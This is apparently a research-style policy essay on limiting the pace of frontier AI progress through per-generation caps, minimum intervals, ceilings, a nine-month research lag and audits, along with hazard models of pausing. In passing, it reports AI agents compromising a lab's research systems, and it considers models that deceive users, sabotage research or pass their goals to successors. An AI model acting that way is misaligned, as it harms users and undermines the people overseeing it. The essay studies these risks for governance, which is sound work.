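Gan also assumes that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in the model, if the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits out a full three-year pause, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from cheating. Even where the agreement is workable in the model, inspection only has to make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, and at the minimum level of inspection a cheater still succeeds 68 percent of the time.

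The direction of the result is much better supported than the date. Whenever the number of chips grows while the frontier stays fixed, cheating takes less time, so an inspection scheme that was adequate at the start eventually becomes inadequate.

### Destroying chips or not building them

Plan A addresses this by making the stored compute destructible. Each country puts its data centres where the other can reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips also need regular coded messages from the other side to keep running. If one country breaks the agreement, the other destroys the violator's data centres and stops sending the messages.

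Forethought doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion takes days, inspectors have to notice it and governments have to act within hours, while the cheating country copies its best models elsewhere. The threat may not be credible either. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here stop a country from punishing a cheat, since its own data centres would be attacked next. Punishment would also mean destroying the chip factories and much of the industry that AI had built. A president who had not signed the agreement might well decide to race instead.

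The alternative is to stop chips from accumulating. Forethought leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would keep catch-up time from falling, because it falls only when research capacity grows. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to Plan A favoured a similar version and guessed that heavy limits on chip supply alone might gain 15 to 30 years. New chips are also easier to control than old ones. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett notes that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, though governments that expect a ban may stockpile them beforehand.

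Limiting chips has drawbacks. felipecalerof objects that it would hurt customers and harmless scientific uses as much as frontier research. Forethought worries that larger models may be a safer route to capability than cleverer ones, because developers can let them reason in language people can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. Forethought still prefers to start with few chips, because governments could add more later if that proved safer but would be unlikely to agree to destroy valuable existing ones.

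Neither approach removes chips that governments have hidden. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms would shorten that time. If they eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on a university laboratory's equipment, neither country could verify that the other was obeying any ceiling. This is one reason Plan A raises its ceiling during the 2030s and aims to finish within a decade or two. Delay also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But according to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses before the plan is finished. The New START treaty, for example,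 limited American and Russian nuclear weapons but expired in 2026.

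## The case for combining a step limit with a minimum interval

A ratio cap alone prevents large jumps, but a lab can still take small steps as fast as it likes. With only a minimum interval, the lab has to wait between generations, but the next generation can be any size. A rule with both restrictions caps total growth over any period and how much of that growth can arrive at once.

Let r be the cap on each generation and m the minimum interval. In a period of length T, a lab can complete one generation on the first day and one more each time a full interval passes. So

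growth over T ≤ r^(⌊T/m⌋ + 1)

where ⌊T/m⌋ is the whole part of T/m. With a fourfold cap and a six-month interval, the worst single year has three generations, on its first day, in the middle and on its last day, for growth of 64×. Ten years have room for 21 generations, an average of about 18× a year, and over longer periods the average approaches 16×.

A yearly cap of 16× would allow the same long-run growth as the combined rule, but a lab could use the whole 16× in one day. Under the combined rule, a lab can gain at most 4× on any day, even after two years without a new model, because unused growth expires, as it does under a trailing limit.

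The bound applies to a single lab whose progress is measured against its own last model. If labs may instead measure from the world's best model, they can exceed the bound by taking turns.

### Choosing the multiple and the interval

A combined rule may not slow progress at all. At 9× a year, the rate Anthropic uses to illustrate ordinary progress, a lab takes 7.6 months to make a fourfold gain, so a six-month minimum interval wouldn't delay it. The lab could also train a model three times as strong every six months. Either way, its models would still improve 9× a year.

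The rule would still protect against acceleration. It would begin to slow the lab once the lab's pace, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, rose by more than about 26 percent. If AI help doubled the pace to 81× a year, the rule would hold long-run growth to 16× a year.

A regulator that wants to slow ordinary progress needs a longer interval or a smaller cap. Halving 9× a year in OOMs leaves 3× a year, so the pair has to satisfy

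m = 12 months × log r / log 3

This is always twice the time the lab would otherwise have taken for the same step. The last column gives the interval that would halve growth of 50× a year, the rate implied by Epoch AI's best guesses.

| Cap per generation | Time the step takes at 9× a year | Interval that halves 9× a year | Interval that halves 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 1.0 months | 2.0 months | 1.1 months |
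| 1.5× | 2.2 months | 4.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 2× | 3.8 months | 7.6 months | 4.3 months |
| 3× | 6.0 months | 12.0 months | 6.7 months |
| 4× | 7.6 months | 15.1 months | 8.5 months |

All the pairs in the third column allow the same long-run growth, but they would differ in practice. A cap of 1.2× gives the smoothest path, but nobody can measure effective compute that precisely. By Redwood Research's central estimate, a gain that small is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. A fourfold cap is easier to check, but with only one new model every 15 months, a lab would be under great pressure to declare each one safe. Doubling every seven or eight months is probably a reasonable compromise, because it leaves time for two or three months of testing.

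Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Even if that were the full interval between generations, the cap on each generation would have to be about 1.2× to 1.3× to halve ordinary progress.

### What a ceiling adds

Under any fixed step limit and minimum interval, effective compute can still grow forever. A ceiling limits the total, and the other two limits control how fast a lab approaches it. Suppose Larch starts at 100 under a ceiling of 10,000, with a fourfold cap and a six-month interval. It can train models at 400, 1,600 and 6,400, then reach the ceiling with its fourth model, 18 months after the first. Under the ceiling alone, it could go straight to 10,000 as soon as it had the chips, with no intermediate models to test.

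The combined rule also helps when a ceiling ends, as long as the cap and interval stay in force. A lab that could otherwise jump from 500 to 40,500 on the day its ceiling was lifted would need four generations and at least 18 months. But if all three limits came from one treaty and the treaty collapsed, the lab could make the jump at once.

### Existing rules and proposals with a clock

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes a combined rule with the same calendar for every company. On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum size of a training run, and companies that have registered their plans may train up to the new limit. The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together. It tests them over the following six months, and on 31 December it approves the ones that passed. If no model passes, it postpones the next increase.

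A lab gains nothing by finishing its model in February instead of June, so it has less reason to cut corners. Labs might also get limited access to one another's models during testing. A lab that had fixed a fault in its own model could then show that a competitor's model still had it.

The plan limits training operations or model size, but not gains from better methods. If the regulator tripled the limit each year and efficiency also tripled, effective compute would grow 9× a year. The plan's author acknowledged that the limit misses these gains, as well as those from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The author trusted regulators to count computation but not to recognise a new algorithmic advance.

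*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes an interval without a step limit, so a lab could make each release as large as it liked. Labs would agree on a minimum gap between each lab's frontier releases, then lengthen it by two weeks after each release until it reached 12 or 24 weeks. If the first gap were two weeks, a lab that released as often as it could would take 132 weeks to reach the 24-week gap. The gap would start small to make the agreement easier to accept, and labs could shorten it again if an outsider raced ahead.

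Anthropic's 2026 policy doesn't set a minimum time between models. In it, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers all its public models, and any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic also publishes separate analyses for significantly more capable models.

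A lab growing 9× a year would improve its models by 1.7× to 3× between reports, and one growing 81× a year would improve them by 3× to 9×. The reporting calendar doesn't limit either rate, and several generations could fit between two reports. It mainly makes the company explain its decisions, including earlier decisions to use a risky model internally.

### A nine-month lag in AI research

The AI Futures Project suggests allowing AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago. Suppose a developer called Larch finishes a new model every January and July. Without the rule, Larch can use each model to help build its successors as soon as training ends. With the rule, it can't use the January model for this until October, when it already has a stronger model from July. Larch would therefore always do its AI-assisted research with a model one or two generations behind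 its best.

The lag matters more when progress is fast. If effective compute grows 9× a year, a nine-month-old model is about 5× behind the frontier. At 81× a year, it is 27× behind. The AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, because they would expect to lose little by it.

It describes two other advantages. The lag would postpone the day when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Companies would also probably release models to the public before using them for their own research, which would give society more warning.

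The AI Futures Project used a model to compare the lag with its other proposal, minimum shares of computation for customers and safety research. In the model, progress under the lag was faster than under the minimum shares at low levels of capability and slower at high levels.

Gan models a similar rule over the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. With the same computing power, AI makes research ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. In this model, delaying progress by a year requires a 21-month lag.

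Putting a nine-month lag into Gan's equations extends the 18 months to about 25.6. If researchers used only the first model, the period would last about 30 months, because Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. The lag therefore causes almost two-thirds of the delay that barring every later model from research would. Gould and Bostock found more delay, about two days for each day of waiting, perhaps partly because their analysis runs to a later endpoint.

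It is much less clear that the delay makes AI safer. Gan's 21-month lag lowers the chance of catastrophe by 6.8 percentage points, from an assumed 75 percent. Across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, the effect ranges from a 12-point rise to a 36-point fall. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the risk by 16.8 points, because the lab spends longer with its most dangerous models.

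A lag in one country could also increase the danger to the world. In Gan's two-country model, a lag in the leading country lowers that country's own risk but raises the total risk while its rival keeps racing. The lag slows the leader most at high capability, where the rival can then catch up.

### What auditors need to see

| Rule | What an auditor must observe | A way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
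| Ratio cap with a minimum interval | Every training run, how strong each model is and when it was finished | Call a new model an update |
| Shared yearly limit on training runs | The size of every large run, and the test results | Improve the model after training |
| Minimum gap between releases | Release dates, and which releases count | Use stronger models internally |
| Reports every three to six months | Publication dates, and the risks of internal models | Take a long time to decide that an internal model is riskier |
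| Nine-month lag | Which models help with research, and when their training ended | Keep training an old model but keep its original date |

Release dates are the easiest to check because they are public. But *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* exempts patches and minor updates, so someone still has to decide what counts as a new model. A lab that increased its model's effective compute by 1.3× a month and called each version an update would more than double that compute in three months.

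A regulator can prevent this by adding up all the changes since the last registered generation. The waiting period annawang proposes works similarly, measuring from the last model to complete its wait. Under that proposal, a developer that wrongly said its model was exempt would face a penalty.

The nine-month lag has a similar weakness. Larch could take a model from last year and train it further on answers from its newest model. The old model would gain some of the newer one's ability, and Larch could still claim that the old model's training had ended long ago. The rule could restart the nine months after any further training, but then even a small repair would take the model out of research for most of a year.

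A lab can get around any limit that counts only releases by holding models back. Starting from a model at 100, Larch could train models at 400, 1,600 and 6,400 within a few months, then release one every six months. Each release would comply with the rule because it would be four times as strong as the one before, but Larch's researchers would already be using a model 64 times as strong as the original. To prevent this, the interval has to start when a model finishes training, and the cap has to cover unreleased models.

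Auditors therefore need to see inside the company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators with employee-like access among Amodei's principles for legislation. METR has already had similar access at Anthropic, according to the AI Futures Project. Under Anthropic's policy, an outside party also checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgments about risk were right. A yearly check would be too slow to enforce a six-month interval, since a lab could start its next generation early and finish it before the auditor arrived.

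A lab might also train several models at once. Suppose the rule sets a 12-month interval for each model family, but measures the fourfold step from the lab's best model. With two families released six months apart, the lab could grow 16× a year instead of 4×. The interval should therefore apply to the whole company, including any firms it controls. Even then, a lab could train ten versions of its next model in parallel and keep the best. That wouldn't break the cap, but it would help the lab make more progress in each interval, unless a budget limited its total computation.

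### When a safety fix has to wait

A fixed interval can also delay repairs. Suppose Larch releases a model in January and discovers in February that it sometimes deceives its users. A corrected model might be ready in March, but a strict six-month interval would keep Larch from using it until July. Larch would have to keep the faulty model in service or go back to an older one.

The simplest exemption would let a lab replace a model at any time with one that is no stronger. The replacement wouldn't restart the interval or raise the baseline for the next step, so the lab couldn't use repairs to speed up its progress. Someone would still have to check that the new model was no stronger.

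Sometimes only a stronger model can deal with an emergency, such as an attack by another AI system. annawang would let an auditor approve one named version for early use, only to respond to a particular incident. A legislature or standards body would then have to confirm or cancel the approval. For the nine-month lag, the AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. One of its suggestions is to allow safety research only with computation whose results the company must publish.

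An interval can also be too short. If Larch needs nine months to understand why its model deceives people, a six-month interval lets it build a stronger model before it finds out. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* avoids this by requiring companies to pass a test as well as wait for the next scheduled date. But one reader expected that a regulator with this power would stop progress indefinitely near superintelligence, because every model would then look at least somewhat dangerous. As a safeguard, the plan deregulates models once they are two or three generations old. This would eventually help a company if the regulator rejected its model but approved others. If the regulator rejected every model, though, there would be no new generations, and the safeguard would never take effect.

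## How quickly one generation can follow another

A minimum interval between generations strengthens a ratio cap only if labs would otherwise finish generations faster than the interval allows. If a new generation always took a year, a fourfold cap alone would limit a lab to 4× a year.

### Release dates in 2025 and 2026

The table lists the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic over about a year, leaving out smaller versions and most models specialised for coding.

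| OpenAI | Released | Days since the last | Anthropic | Released | Days since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 48 | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 Nov 2025 | 97 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 29 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 56 |
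| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |

The average gap between releases is 69 days for both companies. A lab that grows 9× a year and releases a model every 69 days improves its models by about 1.5× each time. If it doubled its pace to 81× a year, each step would be 2.3×. So if every release counts as a generation, a lab could stay under a fourfold cap at either pace without releasing models more often. Even at 2,500× a year, double the pace implied by Epoch AI's best guesses, it would only have to release a model every 64 days instead of every 69.

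Google was slower in 2025. It took almost eight months to get from Gemini 2.5 Pro in March to Gemini 3 Pro in November.

Releases by different labs can come much closer together. *The November Revolution* describes 24 days from 17 November 2025 in which four organisations showed that the frontier was advancing "not on the timescale of years, but of weeks". But those labs must have started work on their models long before that period, and none had time to learn much from the others' releases.

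Generations are much further apart if only whole-number versions count. On 7 August 2026, a year after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI was still testing GPT-6 Astra. A fourfold cap on each whole-number generation would have held OpenAI to less than 4× a year. The same cap is either very strict or almost irrelevant, depending on which models count. A similar choice would arise under a rule that counted only new pre-training runs.

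Release dates also can't show how long a generation takes to build. A lab with three teams, each needing six months per model, can release one every two months by staggering the teams' work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests requiring leading labs to report their actual build times, especially for pre-training and for post-training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Training time

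*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) says that pre-training a leading model occupies large data centres for several months. If every generation needs such a run and can improve on the last by only a limited amount, even brilliant researchers will spend most of the year waiting for training to finish.

But a lab can partly choose how long a training run lasts. In the 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson imagined a lab whose AI researchers had found ways to make training 10,000 times as efficient. A three-month run would capture the whole gain. A one-month run would use a third of the computation, so the gain in effective compute would be about 3,333×, but the lab could start on the next generation two months sooner.

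Whether that is a good trade depends on how fast methods improve. Suppose a lab wants the best possible model three months from now. It can start a three-month training run today, or keep looking for better methods for two months and then train for one. The shorter run produces the better model only if methods improve more than threefold in those two months, a rate of about 730× a year. At Epoch AI's best guess of 10× a year, they would improve by only 1.5×, so the longer run is better. In the scenario Davidson feared, with efficiency improving 10,000× a year, they would improve by 4.6×, enough to favor the shorter run. Davidson's argument is therefore weak for a lab today, though it would be strong during an explosion of progress.

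The factor of 3 is also lost only once. Once every run lasts a month, each uses as much computation as the one before, and all further improvement in methods goes into stronger models. Shorter runs can also bring each step under a ratio cap. At 4 orders of magnitude of progress a year, a fourfold cap would block three-month runs, which would produce models each 10× as strong as the last, but would allow one-month runs, which would produce steps of about 2.2×.

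Many gains need no new pre-training. Davidson notes that fine-tuning often takes less than 1 percent of the original training computation. If the original training took three months, the same chips could do that fine-tuning in less than a day. Better prompts and better tool-use software often require no training. A single improvement of this kind can raise performance in one domain more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes more than a twentyfold increase.

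A lab probably couldn't keep producing new generations for long by fine-tuning the same underlying model. Eth and Davidson observe that fine-tuning is taking longer and becoming more central to what models can do, so a step that used to be quick may become slow.

They conclude that training time would probably delay runaway progress rather than prevent it. In Davidson's simple model, retraining makes the period between full automation of AI research and strongly superhuman AI one to three times as long. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But a lab has to use part of every efficiency gain to shorten its runs like this, instead of using it all to increase capability.

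### Experiments

Davidson considers the need to run experiments the strongest objection to very fast progress. Researchers find out which ideas work by training models, and the larger experiments take weeks or months. An AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person still has to wait for the results.

More AI researchers can run more experiments, but ideas also get harder to find. Davidson illustrates this with one AI worker who takes three months to write three research papers, which together double its efficiency. The same chips can then run two such workers, who would finish the next doubling in two months if it took four papers, but would need four months if it took eight. Progress therefore slows down if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last, and speeds up if it takes less. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that each doubling took slightly less than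 twice as much work, which is too close to twice to show whether progress would speed up or slow down.

Eth and Davidson later considered what would happen if a lab's supply of chips stopped growing at the moment AI took over the research. They guessed that returns on research effort would be between 0.5 and 2, where anything above 1 means progress keeps accelerating. They put the chance of runaway progress under those conditions at 30 to 60 percent.

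They list several ways to get more out of limited chips. Before OpenAI trained GPT-4, it predicted some of the model's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. AI researchers could make more predictions like this. They could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts, and stop it once the answer is clear. More efficient training also reduces the computation each experiment needs.

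These methods would probably produce only limited progress. In the past, researchers had more chips every year, and each new scale of hardware may have brought easy discoveries that nobody had looked for before. With a fixed number of chips, that supply of discoveries would stop. Researchers may also learn less and less about the frontier from small experiments as the gap between the two grows.

The METR researcher Kwa makes the more general point that if other work strictly limits what a team can finish, faster coding can raise its output only up to that limit. The same applies to a generation of models. Suppose one takes six months, with two spent on thinking and writing code and four on experiments, training and tests. AI that did the first part ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.2 months, and speeding up that part further could never bring the total below four. Davidson describes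 an extreme version of this view, in which AI progress could never be more than two or three times as fast as it is with human researchers.

### The arrival of new chips

The more chips a lab wants, the longer they take to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that a lab can rent a modest number almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. A new data centre takes one to two years to build, and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five. Overall, every tenfold increase in a lab's computing power adds about a year to the wait. If OpenAI's stock of chips kept growing at its recent pace, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the longer waits to delay this until about 2035.

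These times aren't fixed. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Labs could also keep increasing the size of their training runs for another year or two by taking chips from other uses. Epoch AI still thinks the waits will slow AI progress, because fewer new chips also means fewer experiments.

Under a ratio cap, however, the arrival of new chips does little to limit how soon one model can follow another, because a lab can train ten models in a row in the same data centre. Chip supply mainly limits how large a model can be. A shortage would tend to make each step smaller, and a ratio cap allows small steps anyway.

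### Safety testing

A lab can also choose to wait. On 20 July 2026, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down part of its training infrastructure. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it meant to release.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI imposed a further restriction on Astra, limiting work on it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over the next week, the number of chips used for Astra-class models in the training runs it analysed fell by 59 percent. The number used for other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the decline. OpenAI expects that computing power under new restrictions "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A safety measure that delays one model may therefore do little to slow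 the research that leads to the next.

Thorough outside checks are slow. METR's recent study of research at Anthropic took 11 weeks, longer than the average gap between the company's releases in the table above. The comparison is rough, because METR was studying the company's pace rather than testing one model for danger. But if every new model had to wait for an inquiry of that length, a lab could finish no more than about five models a year. Unlike training time, this limit applies only while someone requires the checks.

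### How much AI already speeds up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how much AI has speeded up a lab. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, but its main conclusions are public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

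METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the view that experiments or chips will soon hold progress to its old pace, but the finding covers only a year.

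A lab can double its pace of progress by making each step larger, without releasing models more often. In the release table, the gaps between Anthropic's models are about the same length before and after October 2025, when METR's faster period begins. Larger steps therefore explain the acceleration better than shorter intervals do, at least for the first months of that period.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday, and that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since early 2025. OpenAI's supply of chips had also grown, so agents alone don't explain the increase in experiments. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that when researchers gave agents two- to four-hour tasks in October, the agents completed 46 percent of them without help, up from 23 percent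 in March.

The success rate varied widely with the type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Monitoring is useful, but it doesn't shorten a three-month training run to one month. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and computing power may become a tighter limit.

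Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads the company data as evidence against an approaching explosion. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests the best models should complete tasks almost 27 hours long with 80 percent reliability. By Naam's calculation, the figure for real work is about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 inside Google. Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they favour tasks with clear right and wrong answers, and METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same weakness. But unreliable agents can still speed up research if people can discard the failures quickly, so Naam's figures are better evidence against full automation soon than against the acceleration METR measured.

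METR's estimate has led to forecasts of very rapid progress. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace a lab's best human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Either outcome would put far more pressure on labs to shorten their training runs, but neither forecast is evidence that labs can shorten them.

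### Which intervals are realistic

The next table shows how well the evidence supports each interval and how much growth a fourfold cap would allow in a year if a lab kept to that interval.

| Interval | Support | Growth permitted in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than a year | Documented for GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Less than 4× |
| 69 days | Documented for leading releases by OpenAI and Anthropic, updates included | About 1,500× |
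| 1 month, with a new pre-training run each time | Plausible if methods improve very quickly | About 17 million× |
| 1 day, with fine-tuning alone | Plausible for a short time, until the easy gains run out | No practical limit |
| Ever closer to zero | Only arithmetic | Unlimited |

A fourfold cap per generation would barely restrain labs if updates count as generations, because labs already release models so often. If only new pre-training runs count, the cap could restrain a lab today, when runs take months. It would restrain the lab much less if AI made methods improve so fast that one-month runs became worthwhile.

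The case against ratio caps doesn't depend on the intervals between generations shrinking towards zero. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers, because each year would bring a decade's worth of ordinary progress.

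## Whether danger comes from the size of the jump, the speed or the time spent

A lab that makes ten years of ordinary progress in one year doesn't necessarily run a greater risk than a lab that takes all ten. If the danger comes from reaching each new level of capability, both labs take the same risks, and the fast one takes them sooner. If it comes from having powerful models around, the fast lab spends less time at each level on the way. Going faster increases the total risk only if doubling the speed more than doubles the danger per year, or if protections take time to build.

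### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains, a state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, such as exposure to asteroid strikes, and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single event, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Postponing the event doesn't in itself make it safer, and state risks from other sources keep adding up in the meantime.

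Individual AI models can create both state hazards and step hazards. A model that could help terrorists make a weapon is a state hazard, because every month it is available gives them another chance. Training a stronger model is a step hazard, because the new model may have goals its developers never intended.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, worked out how speed affects each kind. For state hazard, the total danger is the hazard at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent at that level, so moving twice as fast halves it. For step hazard, they let the danger at any moment rise with speed to some power ζ (zeta). Moving faster also shortens the time each unit of progress takes, so

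danger per unit of progress ∝ speed^ζ ÷ speed = speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total danger. Doubling the speed doubles the total danger if ζ is 2 and cuts it by 29 percent if ζ is 0.5.

When both kinds of danger exist and ζ is above 1, one speed is safest. Suppose state hazard is 0.04 a year and step hazard is 0.01 × speed² a year, with speed in OOMs a year. The danger per OOM is then 0.04 ÷ speed + 0.01 × speed, which is lowest at 2 OOMs a year. Going half or twice as fast raises the danger per OOM by a quarter, so a rate cap can be too strict even for someone who cares only about safety.

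A later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. A passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from that version adds that "as long as there is any state risk at all, it remains positive".

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result is weaker evidence against limits on AI than it may seem, because it concerns speeding up all technology evenly. A rate cap would slow AI while work on vaccines, computer security and legislation continued. In one of their examples, protective tools and policies improve with time, however fast the dangerous technology advances, so speeding up that technology can reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Supporters of a rate cap believe AI is in this situation.

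### Gan's hazard formula

Gan puts state hazard, step hazard and safety research into one formula:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The hazard is the chance per month that people irreversibly lose control of AI, given that they haven't already. Hazards add up over time, so 0.01 a month comes to 0.12 over a year, which means about an 11 percent chance of losing control within that year.

F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, for AI that fully automates coding, to 1, for AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task.

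The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a model of capability F. Before any protection, it rises about 1,200-fold over Gan's scenario, from 0.00235 to 2.82.

The step hazard is k(F) × speed, where k(F) is the danger per unit of capability gained. It stops when a lab pauses.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and e^(−S) is the fraction of the danger that remains, so adding 0.69 to S halves both kinds of hazard. In the scenario, a lab that devotes its usual 5 percent of computation to safety reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent with each month of this work, or by about 64 percent with a year of it.

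If safety knowledge doesn't grow, the total step hazard depends only on the distance the lab covers. This corresponds to ζ = 1. Splitting a jump into four steps, or taking those steps more slowly, then doesn't change the total hazard. Now suppose safety knowledge grows at the scenario's usual rate, and Larch plans an advance with a total step hazard of 0.20, spread evenly over the distance.

| Larch's path | Total step hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
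|---|---|---|
| One jump today | 0.20 | 18% |
| Four equal steps today | 0.20 | 18% |
| Four equal steps, three months apart | 0.14 | 13% |
| A nine-month wait, then one jump | 0.09 | 9% |

The last two rows count against small steps. Both paths take nine months, but the single jump is safer because Larch finishes all nine months of research before it advances at all. State hazard would widen the gap, since Larch would spend those months with its weakest model instead of a series of stronger ones. However, the calculation assumes that Larch learns as much from studying its old model as it would from studying the intermediate ones. Supporters of small steps usually believe that it would learn more from the intermediate models.

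Gan finds that, under the formula, a 12-month pause at the start of the scenario lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety during it. Chips accumulate during the pause, so the lab later moves faster through the most dangerous levels and spends less time at each. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the risk, because by then the lab already has a model that is too dangerous to wait with.

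This result contradicts the usual worry that stored compute makes the end of a pause more dangerous. But it assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. Gan points out that the rush after a pause could add risk if the hazard rose faster than that.

### When a large jump is worse than several small ones

A ratio cap needs a different kind of danger, one that grows faster than the jump itself. Suppose the danger of a jump is proportional to the square of its size, J, measured in OOMs. If a lab splits the jump into n equal steps, then

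total danger ∝ n × (J/n)² = J²/n

If danger scales with the square of the gain in orders of magnitude (OOMs), splitting a 256-fold gain into four fourfold steps cuts the total danger to a quarter. The single jump is 2.4 OOMs, which squares to 5.8. Each fourfold step is 0.6 OOMs, and the four squares add up to 1.45.

The table compares this with other possibilities, leaving out any safety research.

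| What the danger depends on | Four equal steps instead of one jump, all within a day | The same steps at half the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time at each level | No change | Twice the danger |
| Total distance | No change | No change |
| The square of each jump | A quarter of the danger | No change |
| The square of the speed | No change | Half the danger |
| The number of new models | Four times the danger | No change |

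The last row would apply if every training run had the same chance of producing a model with the wrong goals, however small the improvement. A ratio cap would then increase the total risk, because a lab would have to train more models to reach the same level.

Danger may plausibly grow with the square of a jump's size, which would support taking small steps. Each added unit of capability may be dangerous in proportion to its distance from the last model the lab understands. In a jump of size J, the average distance is J/2, so the total danger would be proportional to J × J/2.

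But smaller steps then reduce the danger only if the lab understands each new model before it builds the next. If Larch takes four steps in a day, the last model it understands well is still the one it had that morning, so it faces the same danger as if it had made the full jump at once. Even if danger grows with the square of the jump's size, a ratio cap helps only if the lab has time to study each model and uses that time.

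A rate cap can reduce risk even if danger doesn't grow with the square of any quantity. Under Gan's formula, extra time reduces risk whenever it produces enough safety knowledge to outweigh the added state hazard. If safety research produces nothing, slowing down adds danger, as it did under Gan's lag on research models. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares of computation would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the same scenario.

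### Capping the risk itself

Limits on steps, speed or computation are indirect ways to limit danger. The AI Futures Project thinks the ideal rule, if governments could carry it out well, would cap the danger directly. It gives the example of requiring each company to create less than 1 percent existential risk a month.

Several independent assessors would have the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk over a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company could proceed. They would have to assess the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe afterwards.

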